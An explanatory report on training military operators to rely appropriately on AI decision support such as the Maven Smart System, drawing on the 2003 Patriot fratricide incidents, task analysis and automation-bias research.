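# Training military operators to work with AI decision support

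## AI decision support in the military and the people who use it

An AI decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use these systems for tasks ranging from planning supplies to advising on whom to detain. The most contested use is targeting, which involves finding things to attack, ranking them and proposing how to strike them. A system's operators are all the people who use its output in decisions about using force. They include the intelligence analyst who looks at imagery, the crew member at a console, the staff officer who assembles a list of targets and the commander who approves it.

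The military and legal cases for AI decision support both rest on the people who use it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." The law of armed conflict similarly requires a person to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and to answer for that judgement. In its observations on its own *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross adds that the person must be able to scrutinise the software's output and disregard it. Armed forces rely largely on training to give people that ability.

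### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. Analysts at that time often spent sixteen hours a day watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to the *Written Statement for the Record* of Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The project's engineers wanted software to watch the video and alert the analyst when something appeared. The current system also combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one shared map, and its users can take a target from first sighting to strike order without switching systems. Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer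 from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At least half of the September users had therefore worked with it for less than nine months. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a domain such as space) held licences. NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June (Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). The US Army announced in March that it would build Maven into its training and education (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

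Much of this growth came with the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Software did not necessarily find all these targets. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said that fixed sites usually come from a list that Central Command has kept for decades and that military lawyers examine, with another human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. AI helps mostly with unknown or moving targets. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a former senior defence official rejected the idea that AI was running the war. Outsiders cannot check how many of the targets AI helped to find, because the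 Pentagon, citing operational security, declined to answer questions about how the commands use Maven.

### One target, from detection to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a mobile target, a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at the edge of a village. Computer-vision models trained on labelled images of launchers search the video for matching shapes. When they find one, a yellow box with a label appears on an intelligence analyst's screen. The analyst sees the box, the picture around it and its location on a map, but most of the footage without boxes goes unwatched because there is too much of it. The technology chief of one satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

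The analyst now decides whether the label is right. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley described this step as "left click, right click, left click", after which the detection enters a shared workflow. Targeting staff then confirm what the object is and where it is, decide which candidates are valid and lawful targets, and rank those by priority. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can help at this stage. A former chief technology officer of Maven's imagery side has described them interpreting an adversary's intent, drafting possible courses of action and finding patterns across thousands of detections.

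For a fires officer, who matches weapons to targets, the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or batteries that could hit the launcher. The officer can compare the time each would need, its distance and its fuel. The proposal then goes up the chain of command for approval. Probasco (2024) notes in *Building the Tech Coalition* that Maven tailors each screen to the user's role and security clearance, so the commander may not see what the analyst saw. By this point the launcher is a confirmed entry with a priority and a recommended weapon. If the commander approves, the order goes to the firing unit, and analysts later study new images to assess the damage.

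Each person in this sequence works further from the video than the one before. If the truck was in fact a water tanker, the analyst had the best chance of noticing, having looked at the video. The fires officer took the word "launcher" as given and worked on which weapon could reach it soonest. The commander can still ask to see the footage, but has to think of asking. The ICRC warns of cascading errors in machine-learning systems, which start in one function and spread through all those that follow. People who each trust the previous step will pass errors on just as readily.

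Probasco describes the older process as inefficient and open to error, with staff collecting data, seeking permission and matching munitions by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that reversed those shares would give operators more time for judgement, provided that commanders let them keep it.

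That condition may not hold. Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions and never checked one another's work, they would have 72 seconds for each. Stanley testified that Maven cut targeting timelines in the Iran war "from days into seconds", but gave a more modest figure, weeks to hours, for synchronising targeting across Central Command's region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review what they receive and that mistakes will follow. The article also discusses the strike on a school in Minab, which killed 156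 civilians on the first day of the war.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate often confuses decision support systems with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) use this definition in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* and argue that years of diplomacy about such weapons have drawn attention away from software used earlier, when people are still deciding what to attack. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) sorts the best-known examples. The American Patriot and Israeli Iron Dome air-defence systems have automatic firing modes. Maven is decision support, as are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to help choose targets in the Gaza war.

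The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear in use than in the definitions. A complex system can merge many analyses, each of which once involved a person, into one proposed plan. The ICRC observes that the user then has only one judgement left to make, whether to rely on the system, and warns of a human "rubber stamp". An officer who approves every proposal within seconds has the legal duties of a decision-maker but about as much effect on the outcome as someone who has just switched on an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues object even to the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when it can also weaken it. In practice, the difference between the two kinds of system depends on what the operator can do in the time available, which depends partly on training.

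### Relying on the system too much and too little

Researchers who study people at work with automation have a small vocabulary for what can go right and wrong.

In *supervisory control*, a person oversees an automated process instead of carrying it out by hand. A Patriot crew does this when it watches the system engage incoming missiles automatically and stands ready to stop it. Crews failed at this task in Iraq in 2003, when Patriots shot down allied aircraft.

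In *human-AI teaming*, people and AI systems share a task and rely on each other's work. For example, Maven searches video, an analyst confirms what it finds, and Maven then ranks weapons for use against the confirmed targets.

*Automation bias* is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. An operator can follow wrong advice, as when the analyst accepts the label "launcher" on a vehicle that a careful look would have shown to be a water tanker. An operator can also miss what the system did not flag, as when the analyst moves on from a frame with no yellow box even though a launcher is in plain view.

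*Algorithm aversion* is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. An example is a fires officer who sees the software recommend one unsuitable aircraft and afterwards picks every weapon by hand, with worse results.

*Calibrated reliance* means following a system as often as its accuracy in the current situation warrants. For example, an analyst with calibrated reliance on Maven accepts most of its vehicle labels in clear desert light, where the models do well, but examines each one closely when it starts to snow.

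Trainers have to aim for calibrated reliance because correcting over-reliance can cause under-reliance, and the reverse. An instructor who shows a class repeated striking failures may cure automation bias but leave operators who ignore good advice. That can also kill, since a correct warning may concern an incoming missile or a column of refugees. How much reliance a system deserves varies with the place, the weather, the kind of target and the software version, and the operator has to judge it without knowing the right answer.

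### Where the systems fail, and why people miss it

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Probasco works, has set out for commanders the main limits of these systems, some of which concern scope. An AI system tends to fail where conditions differ from those in its training data, and people are apt to ask a flexible system with no well-defined use for things that nobody has tested. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps met a mild case of the first problem when shifting weather degraded one of Maven's algorithms. Probasco reports that they noticed, told the developers and got a better version. The error was easy to catch because it recurred with the weather and many people saw it.

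Poor data is harder for an operator to spot from a console. Sensors cover some places well and others hardly at all, enemies hide and deceive, and there are few records of real combat to learn from. A map built on such data can look complete when it is not, and an operator will notice only by asking what the sensors could not have detected.

Some uncertainty also remains no matter how much data the software has. Software can predict a missile's flight from physical laws, but it has no comparable model of what an enemy commander will decide tomorrow. In an ICRC example of the output militaries hope for, the software predicts with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and advises striking it with long-range artillery. Even if that figure is accurate, about one in seven vehicles identified this way is something else, and the advice to fire looks the same for those vehicles as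 for the tanks.

Knowledge of such limits also goes out of date. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors revised Maven in 90-day cycles. Anthropic's language model, Claude, powered Maven's language functions and was used through Maven during the Iran war, according to CSIS. But Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the terms of their contract, and the Pentagon prepared to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, DefenseScoop reported. An operator who had learned one model's weaknesses would have to learn those of its replacement.

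The human reviewer is there to catch the software's errors, which is difficult for anyone to do. Errors are probably rare by the time nominations reach approval. Suppose, for illustration, that one nomination in 200 is wrong and a reviewer handles 50 in a shift. The reviewer would then see an error about once every four shifts, and a colleague who approved everything unread would be right 99.5 per cent of the time. At the same rate, 13,000 targets would include 65 wrong ones, and the reviewer might not learn which they were. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer after a strike.

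The errors are also plausible. A computer-vision model marks objects that resemble its training examples, so a false detection of a launcher will usually look something like a launcher to the analyst too. CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. Analysts in a war zone expect to see launchers, and the ICRC notes that people over-rely most easily on output that fits what they already expected.

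Finally, the ICRC observes that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and an enemy will look for such failures and try to cause them. An instructor can train a class on every known fault of Maven, such as mislabelled trucks, stale images and an algorithm that performs worse in snow. How far a commander's approval can be relied on depends on whether this practice also helps people notice faults they were not taught, which is a question about how people learn.

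## Working out what Patriot missile crews needed to learn

Before instructors can teach people to catch a system's errors, they have to know what that involves. They find out through job and task analysis, which lists what someone must be able to do in a job. The US Army's Patriot missile crews are the best-documented example of operators trained from the wrong list. In March and April 2003, they shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew while doing largely what their instructors had taught them.

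Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's problems to the automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use this mode because the software could not reliably sort out ambiguous tracks in crowded airspace. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles leave people too little time to manage each step of an interception. The Army had great faith in the result, and afterwards it gave crews less training and staffed them with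 less experienced people, although supervising the software was harder to do well than working the system by hand.

### Three incidents in eleven days

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, their system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named the dead as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

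*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) examines those procedures more closely and lists eight contributory factors, most of them outside the crew's control. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and was so broad that a descending jet fitted it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. They also lacked the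 codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The inquiry also listed training as a contributing factor. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not Iraq's particular weapons or false alarms. The inquiry judged that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them while they waited, and without practice on false alarms they had little basis for weighing that danger against the danger of shooting down a friendly aircraft.

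Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes a pilot who said Patriots were locking on to friendly aircraft "on a regular basis".

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered launchers down to standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq. Hawley says that no missile existed and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first launcher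 to become ready fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The pilot died. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account of how the error began, according to a 2004 news story that the AI Incident Database reprints. It said a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's coordination centre, which then labelled the jet's path a missile track. Hawley puts more weight on the order. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unfair and a product of hindsight.

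### What the inquiries said about training

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The system ran largely on automatic, and its operators had learned to trust its software. The panel thought this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also faulted the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which was known from exercises to perform poorly, and the weak links between batteries and other air-defence systems.

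With about 60 batteries watching so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. Hawley counts eleven engagements of supposed missiles, two of which hit friendly aircraft. By that count, a crew about to fire had nearly a one in five chance of being wrong. Training planners could not have known that figure in advance, but they could have foreseen that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber missiles.

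Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Army's own Board of Inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". The Board called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Drills work well for setting up a launcher, where the steps are the same every time. But the Army taught the air battle in much the same way and took a well-executed drill as proof that a crew was ready.

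Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation" among operators. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, researchers at the laboratory, recommended that the Army redefine the operator's role so that operators actually oversaw the software, instead of telling crews to pay more attention. They also recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise the job required. By their definition, people control a firing decision only if they have consciously worked it out, whether or not they pressed the button.

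Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference. In his view, operators had too little time and information to overrule the system's classifications, and the real failure came years earlier, when the contractor developed the software without enough feedback from the soldiers who would use it. But part of his evidence also counts against the trainers. Testers had already identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, yet the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training, which it could have done without new software. Ding's argument is stronger in the F/A-18 case, because an on-screen warning that the system would fire, with a prompt to confirm, would probably have protected the pilot better than any course.

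### From a job to an exercise

Hawley and colleagues define training as relevant practice with feedback. A simulator or a game can provide a place for that practice, but only if the trainer knows what people have to practise. They set out five steps for designing instruction:

1. State what trainees must be able to do on the job.
2. Break each of these performances down into smaller activities, including mental ones, until every piece is something trainees can already do.
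3. Devise situations that lead trainees through the activities they have to learn.
4. Have trainees practise the simplest activities and combine them step by step into harder ones.
5. Give enough practice, with feedback, for trainees to reach the required level at each stage.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the job and task analysis, and the remaining steps can be no better than its results. The analysis has to start from the conditions in which people now use the system. Trainers are often tempted to update an old task list instead, because a thorough analysis is slow and expensive. A 2003 Defense Science Board report found that the Army rarely did the analysis properly and called this an "original sin" that harmed training for as long as a system stayed in service.

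Patriot had changed so much that updating the old analysis would not have been enough. A new analysis for Kuwait in 2003 would have had to cover how to tell a false track from a real one, which means of identification were missing that night, how long a crew could safely wait, and what a given order would do in the current mode.

Most practice for this kind of work takes place in simulated situations, and the researchers adapt a training cycle that Cannon-Bowers and colleagues published in 1998. Trainers use the inventory of skills from the task analysis to write learning objectives, then choose scenario events to match those objectives. In this kind of instruction "the scenario is the curriculum", so trainees will practise spotting a false track only if the script contains one. Trainers then choose measures, which are descriptions of behaviour precise enough for an observer to say whether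 it occurred, and standards for judging whether it was good enough. If it was not, they diagnose why and use the diagnosis in the after-action review, a structured discussion after the exercise of what happened, why, and what to change. Trainees then practise the weak parts again as soon as possible.

### Reviewing an AI target nomination

The method is easier to judge on a present-day targeting task. Suppose a trainer wants to prepare the analyst from the earlier example, who has to decide whether the truck by the village is really a launcher. Step 1 defines the analyst's job as accepting the label, rejecting it or asking for more evidence, and passing any remaining doubt to the next person in the chain. "Reviews the nomination" would be too vague, because it would also describe an analyst who just glances at the box and clicks.

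Step 2 breaks this down. The analyst has to judge the vehicle's shape separately from the label, check the age of the image, and find out whether a second report comes from a different sensor or merely repeats the first. Stating a doubt is a separate skill, because a fires officer can check "the rear section is round, like a tank for liquids" but can do little with "not sure about this one." The breakdown can stop there only if new analysts already know how to read aerial images. The table shows how the rest of the cycle might look.

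| Stage | In the nomination exercise |
|---|---|
| Learning objective | Catch a wrong vehicle label before the nomination moves on |
| Event | The software labels a water tanker "launcher" with high confidence, among many correct labels. Earlier footage, which the analyst can call up, shows the truck filling at a well |
| Measure | Whether the analyst looks for further evidence before deciding |
| Standard | The analyst stops the tanker in the time allowed and lets the real launchers through |
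| Diagnosis | The analyst did not look, looked and misread the image, or noticed the problem and assumed that somebody else would check |
| Feedback | The instructor replays the footage, asks what the analyst saw at each point, and runs a similar case the same day |

The wrong label is a seeded error, a mistake that trainers place in an exercise on purpose. The real launchers are just as important, because without them an analyst could pass by rejecting everything. Diagnosis is the most important stage, because three analysts who all approve the tanker may need three different remedies. If trainers recorded only "missed" on the score sheet, they would send all three back to the same lesson.

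### Where a list of tasks falls short

Conventional task analysis suits work that follows a fixed sequence, with clear rules for exceptions. Operators running an air battle instead choose each step in response to what they notice, and different routes can lead to essentially the same result, which Hawley and colleagues call equifinality. One analyst might identify the water tanker by calling up old footage, another by asking the drone crew for a lower pass, and a third by remembering that the village has no piped water. An examiner using a checklist based on the first route would mark the other two down. Decision time is also a poor measure of performance, because a slow decision may be a careful one.

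The opposite error is more dangerous. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle as a whole. Our analyst could open the image, confirm the coordinates, check the time stamp and complete the form correctly and within the limit, without wondering why a missile launcher would stop at a well. The researchers therefore want standards for the whole job, or large parts of it, which trainers would test on benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. They keep individual task checks for the early stages of a course.

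Automation also makes step 4 harder. On older equipment, operators could begin with simple situations and work up to harder ones. A highly automated system often does the simple parts and leaves people only the hard ones, so they never develop the skills that judgement depends on. Hawley and colleagues list as an open question whether operators must first learn in a less automated setting. For the analyst, this might mean some weeks of searching video and labelling vehicles by hand before seeing any yellow boxes.

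Because of these difficulties, the researchers distinguish training from education. Armed forces have traditionally used training to prepare people for jobs that a conventional task analysis can describe completely, and education for jobs that it cannot. Training suits a soldier who sets up a launcher, but one who supervises the firing software has become more like a manager and needs some of the education that armies usually reserve for officers headed for higher command.

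Hawley and colleagues draw on the psychologist Donald Norman, who described how learners collect facts, turn them into skill through practice, and eventually rebuild their whole understanding of the job. Courses and simulators can provide the facts and the practice. Rebuilding that understanding takes reflection, and the researchers think it happens best in private study or formal military education. People without a sound mental model of a system can cope while everything works but often don't know what to do when something fails. An officer who understood that standby was the only thing preventing an automatic shot would have hesitated before ordering the launchers to ready.

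Education is harder to test than training, so it is harder to hold to the objective standards that the researchers themselves demand. Benchmark scenarios help when somebody knows the right answer, as the exercise designer knows that the truck is a tanker. But there is no known right answer to whether the expected harm to a village would be excessive in relation to the destruction of one launcher. An instructor can at most examine the trainee's reasons for that judgment, and experienced commanders and lawyers may disagree about them.

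Even the parts of the job that task analysis can describe are often taught badly. Hawley and colleagues name eight "training demons" that they had routinely seen in Army courses, starting with poor task analysis itself. Courses of fixed length move everyone on at the same time, whatever they have learned. Lectures teach people about the job when they need to practise doing it. Crews play freely through simulator scenarios without a coach, and can rehearse the same mistake all week. Planners put their hopes in new devices, and instructors teach what worked for them. Inadequate standards and weak after-action reviews then hide what crews have failed to learn. Any force that gives new software to tens of thousands of people within months will be tempted to repeat several of these mistakes, since a briefing on the screens is much quicker to arrange than supervised practice.

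### The same automation in the Army and the Navy

What Patriot crews learned depended on more than the equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot step by step with Aegis, a US Navy system that defends ships and has very similar functions. Both systems can identify radar tracks, rank threats and fire without human action, while leaving a person able to halt the engagement, but the two services used them differently. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement Patriot's default setting. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do the work by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at any contact that did not reply.

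Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The contrast is real but not absolute, because the same Navy manual tells crews that they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too. The record also doesn't establish that the Navy's approach was safer. In 1988, three years before the manual was issued, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the system had supplied accurate data. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

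The comparison matters to training designers because it shows that an operator's job depends partly on the organisation. Army operators mainly had to confirm the software's classification quickly, while Navy operators with similar equipment had to reach a classification with the software's help. A task analysis of only the screens and buttons would have listed much the same tasks for both. The many commands that use Maven probably need more than one task list for the same reason.

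### What the Army changed

Some early remedies concerned equipment. The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, including satellite radio that gave battalion headquarters better voice and data links. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, wrote in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

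The training changed less. In 2017, Hawley thought the most important gain was that the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. The Army had also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a shot. Courses now included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. But most of this was an addition to the old curriculum, courses were little longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations that were new to them.

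One would expect that pattern if crews had learned the particular failures of 2003 as a few more drills. The researchers had warned of this in 2006, when they wrote that those failures were examples of a whole class of possible anomalies and that future wars would bring others. By 2017, Hawley had become less hopeful. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, and he said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still thought that crews had to learn, through experience and hard cases, when they could trust the system and when they needed to look more closely.

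## Teaching operators when to rely on the system

Calibration training aims to teach operators to rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants, which is much the skill that Hawley still thought Patriot crews had to learn. A full course for the analyst who checks vehicle labels would cover how reliable the system is expected to be, what causes its errors, and the conditions in which they occur. It would also include practice with errors and a routine for checking labels before accepting them. Each part should change a different aspect of how the analyst works.

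Expected reliability comes first because an analyst who starts with the wrong figure will check the system's output too much or too little from the first day. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) note in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* that people accept advice more readily when they judge an aid to be more reliable. Analysts also need figures for different conditions, because labels that are right 95 per cent of the time overall might be right 99 per cent of the time in open desert and 80 per cent in snow.

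Knowing the causes of errors should help the analyst expect mistakes that no instructor has listed. An analyst who knows that the model identifies vehicles by shape will be wary of a concrete pipe on a trailer as well as a water tanker. The analyst can notice the conditions in which errors are likely, such as snow, an old image or last week's software update, before studying the vehicle. Nobody can examine every label closely, so knowing these conditions lets the analyst decide which labels to focus on.

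People can know that a system makes mistakes and still not look for them. Practice with errors should make looking for them a habit. The checking routine puts the steps from the task analysis in a fixed order, and the analyst examines the vehicle's shape before reading the label so that the label does not influence what the analyst sees.

### Counting two kinds of mistake

To find out whether a course works, a trainer has to count both the wrong nominations that analysts accept and the right ones they reject. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. An analyst who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones stops 30 and accepts 20. If the same analyst rejects 4 per cent of the 950 right ones, the force loses 38 good nominations. Haste might cut detection to 20 per cent, in which case the analyst would accept 40 wrong nominations. The table gives figures for other hypothetical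 analysts.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Errors that pass | Good nominations lost | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Hurried | 20% | 4% | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 20% | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Better trained | 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The careful analyst makes more mistakes than a colleague who approves everything unread. A trainer who scored only the percentage of correct decisions would rate the colleague higher, at 95 per cent against 94.2. That ranking makes sense only if attacking a water tanker is no worse than rejecting a correct nomination of a real launcher. Someone has to decide how many correct nominations it is acceptable to lose to prevent one mistaken attack, and commanders and lawyers are better placed to do so than a course designer.

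A course full of dramatic failures could easily produce the suspicious reviewer. This reviewer lets 10 errors through, half as many as the careful analyst, but rejects 152 more good nominations. A reviewer can make this change simply by rejecting more nominations, without becoming more skilled. The better-trained reviewer catches as many errors as the suspicious one but rejects fewer good nominations, which requires getting better at telling a launcher from a tanker.

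Even the careful analyst is wrong in 38 of 68 rejections. Any reviewer of a fairly accurate system will have this problem, and it can be hard to accept because colleagues will remember the launchers that got away. If snow raised the number of wrong nominations to 200 in 1,000, the same analyst working the same way would be right in about four out of five rejections but would let 80 errors through.

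### Explaining the system's limits

The easiest way to influence how much people rely on a system is to tell them what it does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 418 members of the British public. Each participant saw an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each assessment included a score for the likelihood of cancer, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

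The researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no examples, and others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones or both. The last group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer a great deal, even though the lesion was the same. Only this demonstration made a reliable difference to how well people's ratings matched the system's performance. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the difference appeared in only three of six analyses of trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. Whether the examples showed confident or doubtful predictions made no difference.

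Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Analysts lack the same feedback when the labels they accept move on to the targeting staff without any report back. The finding is therefore better evidence about missing feedback than about experience. It also applies only to ratings, because participants never had to accept or reject a prediction and face the consequences.

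Instructors can also teach operators about automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight-simulator study in which participants who had heard about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. However, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The two findings are compatible if instruction weakens the bias without removing it, which is probably the most a briefing can achieve.

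Adding more explanation to the screen may not help. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants did a visual search task modelled on finding ships on a naval radar screen. Aids that directed their attention helped them, but making the automation more transparent did not. There is better evidence for having operators commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite controlled research in which people who had to do this relied less on wrong advice. A software designer could hide the AI's label until the analyst has entered a view, though this would add some seconds to every nomination.

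### Practising with errors

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published a series of experiments between 2008 and 2012 on how encountering a system's errors early affects the people using it. They used a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system, which ran by itself until a part such as an oxygen valve broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm and named the fault. Participants could confirm the diagnosis at once or first open the readings needed to check it, usually two to four. Two side tasks kept them busy, and the computer logged every click so the researchers could see what they had checked.

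In the first of these experiments, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people. Some saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21 per cent of participants accepted a false diagnosis when the aid eventually gave one. That is about five people, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that practice with errors improves checking than that it prevents wrong decisions.

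A later experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), examined decisions directly. Its participants were 88 engineering students, who spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand and then had to pass a test. The researchers told all of them that the diagnostic aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. The aid then gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before accepted this false diagnosis (20.4 per cent), against two of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent). Both groups had received the same warning, so the difference came from the earlier failure.

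Reichenbach and colleagues expected complacency to build on itself, with each correct diagnosis raising trust and people checking less each time nothing went wrong. Trust did grow with correct diagnoses, though it dropped sharply after one early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking held up better. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early error still opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among the others, and took no longer to decide. Asking soldiers how much they trust a system may therefore tell a trainer little about whether they still check it. However, the longest session lasted only about two hours, and an analyst may see weeks of correct labels between errors.

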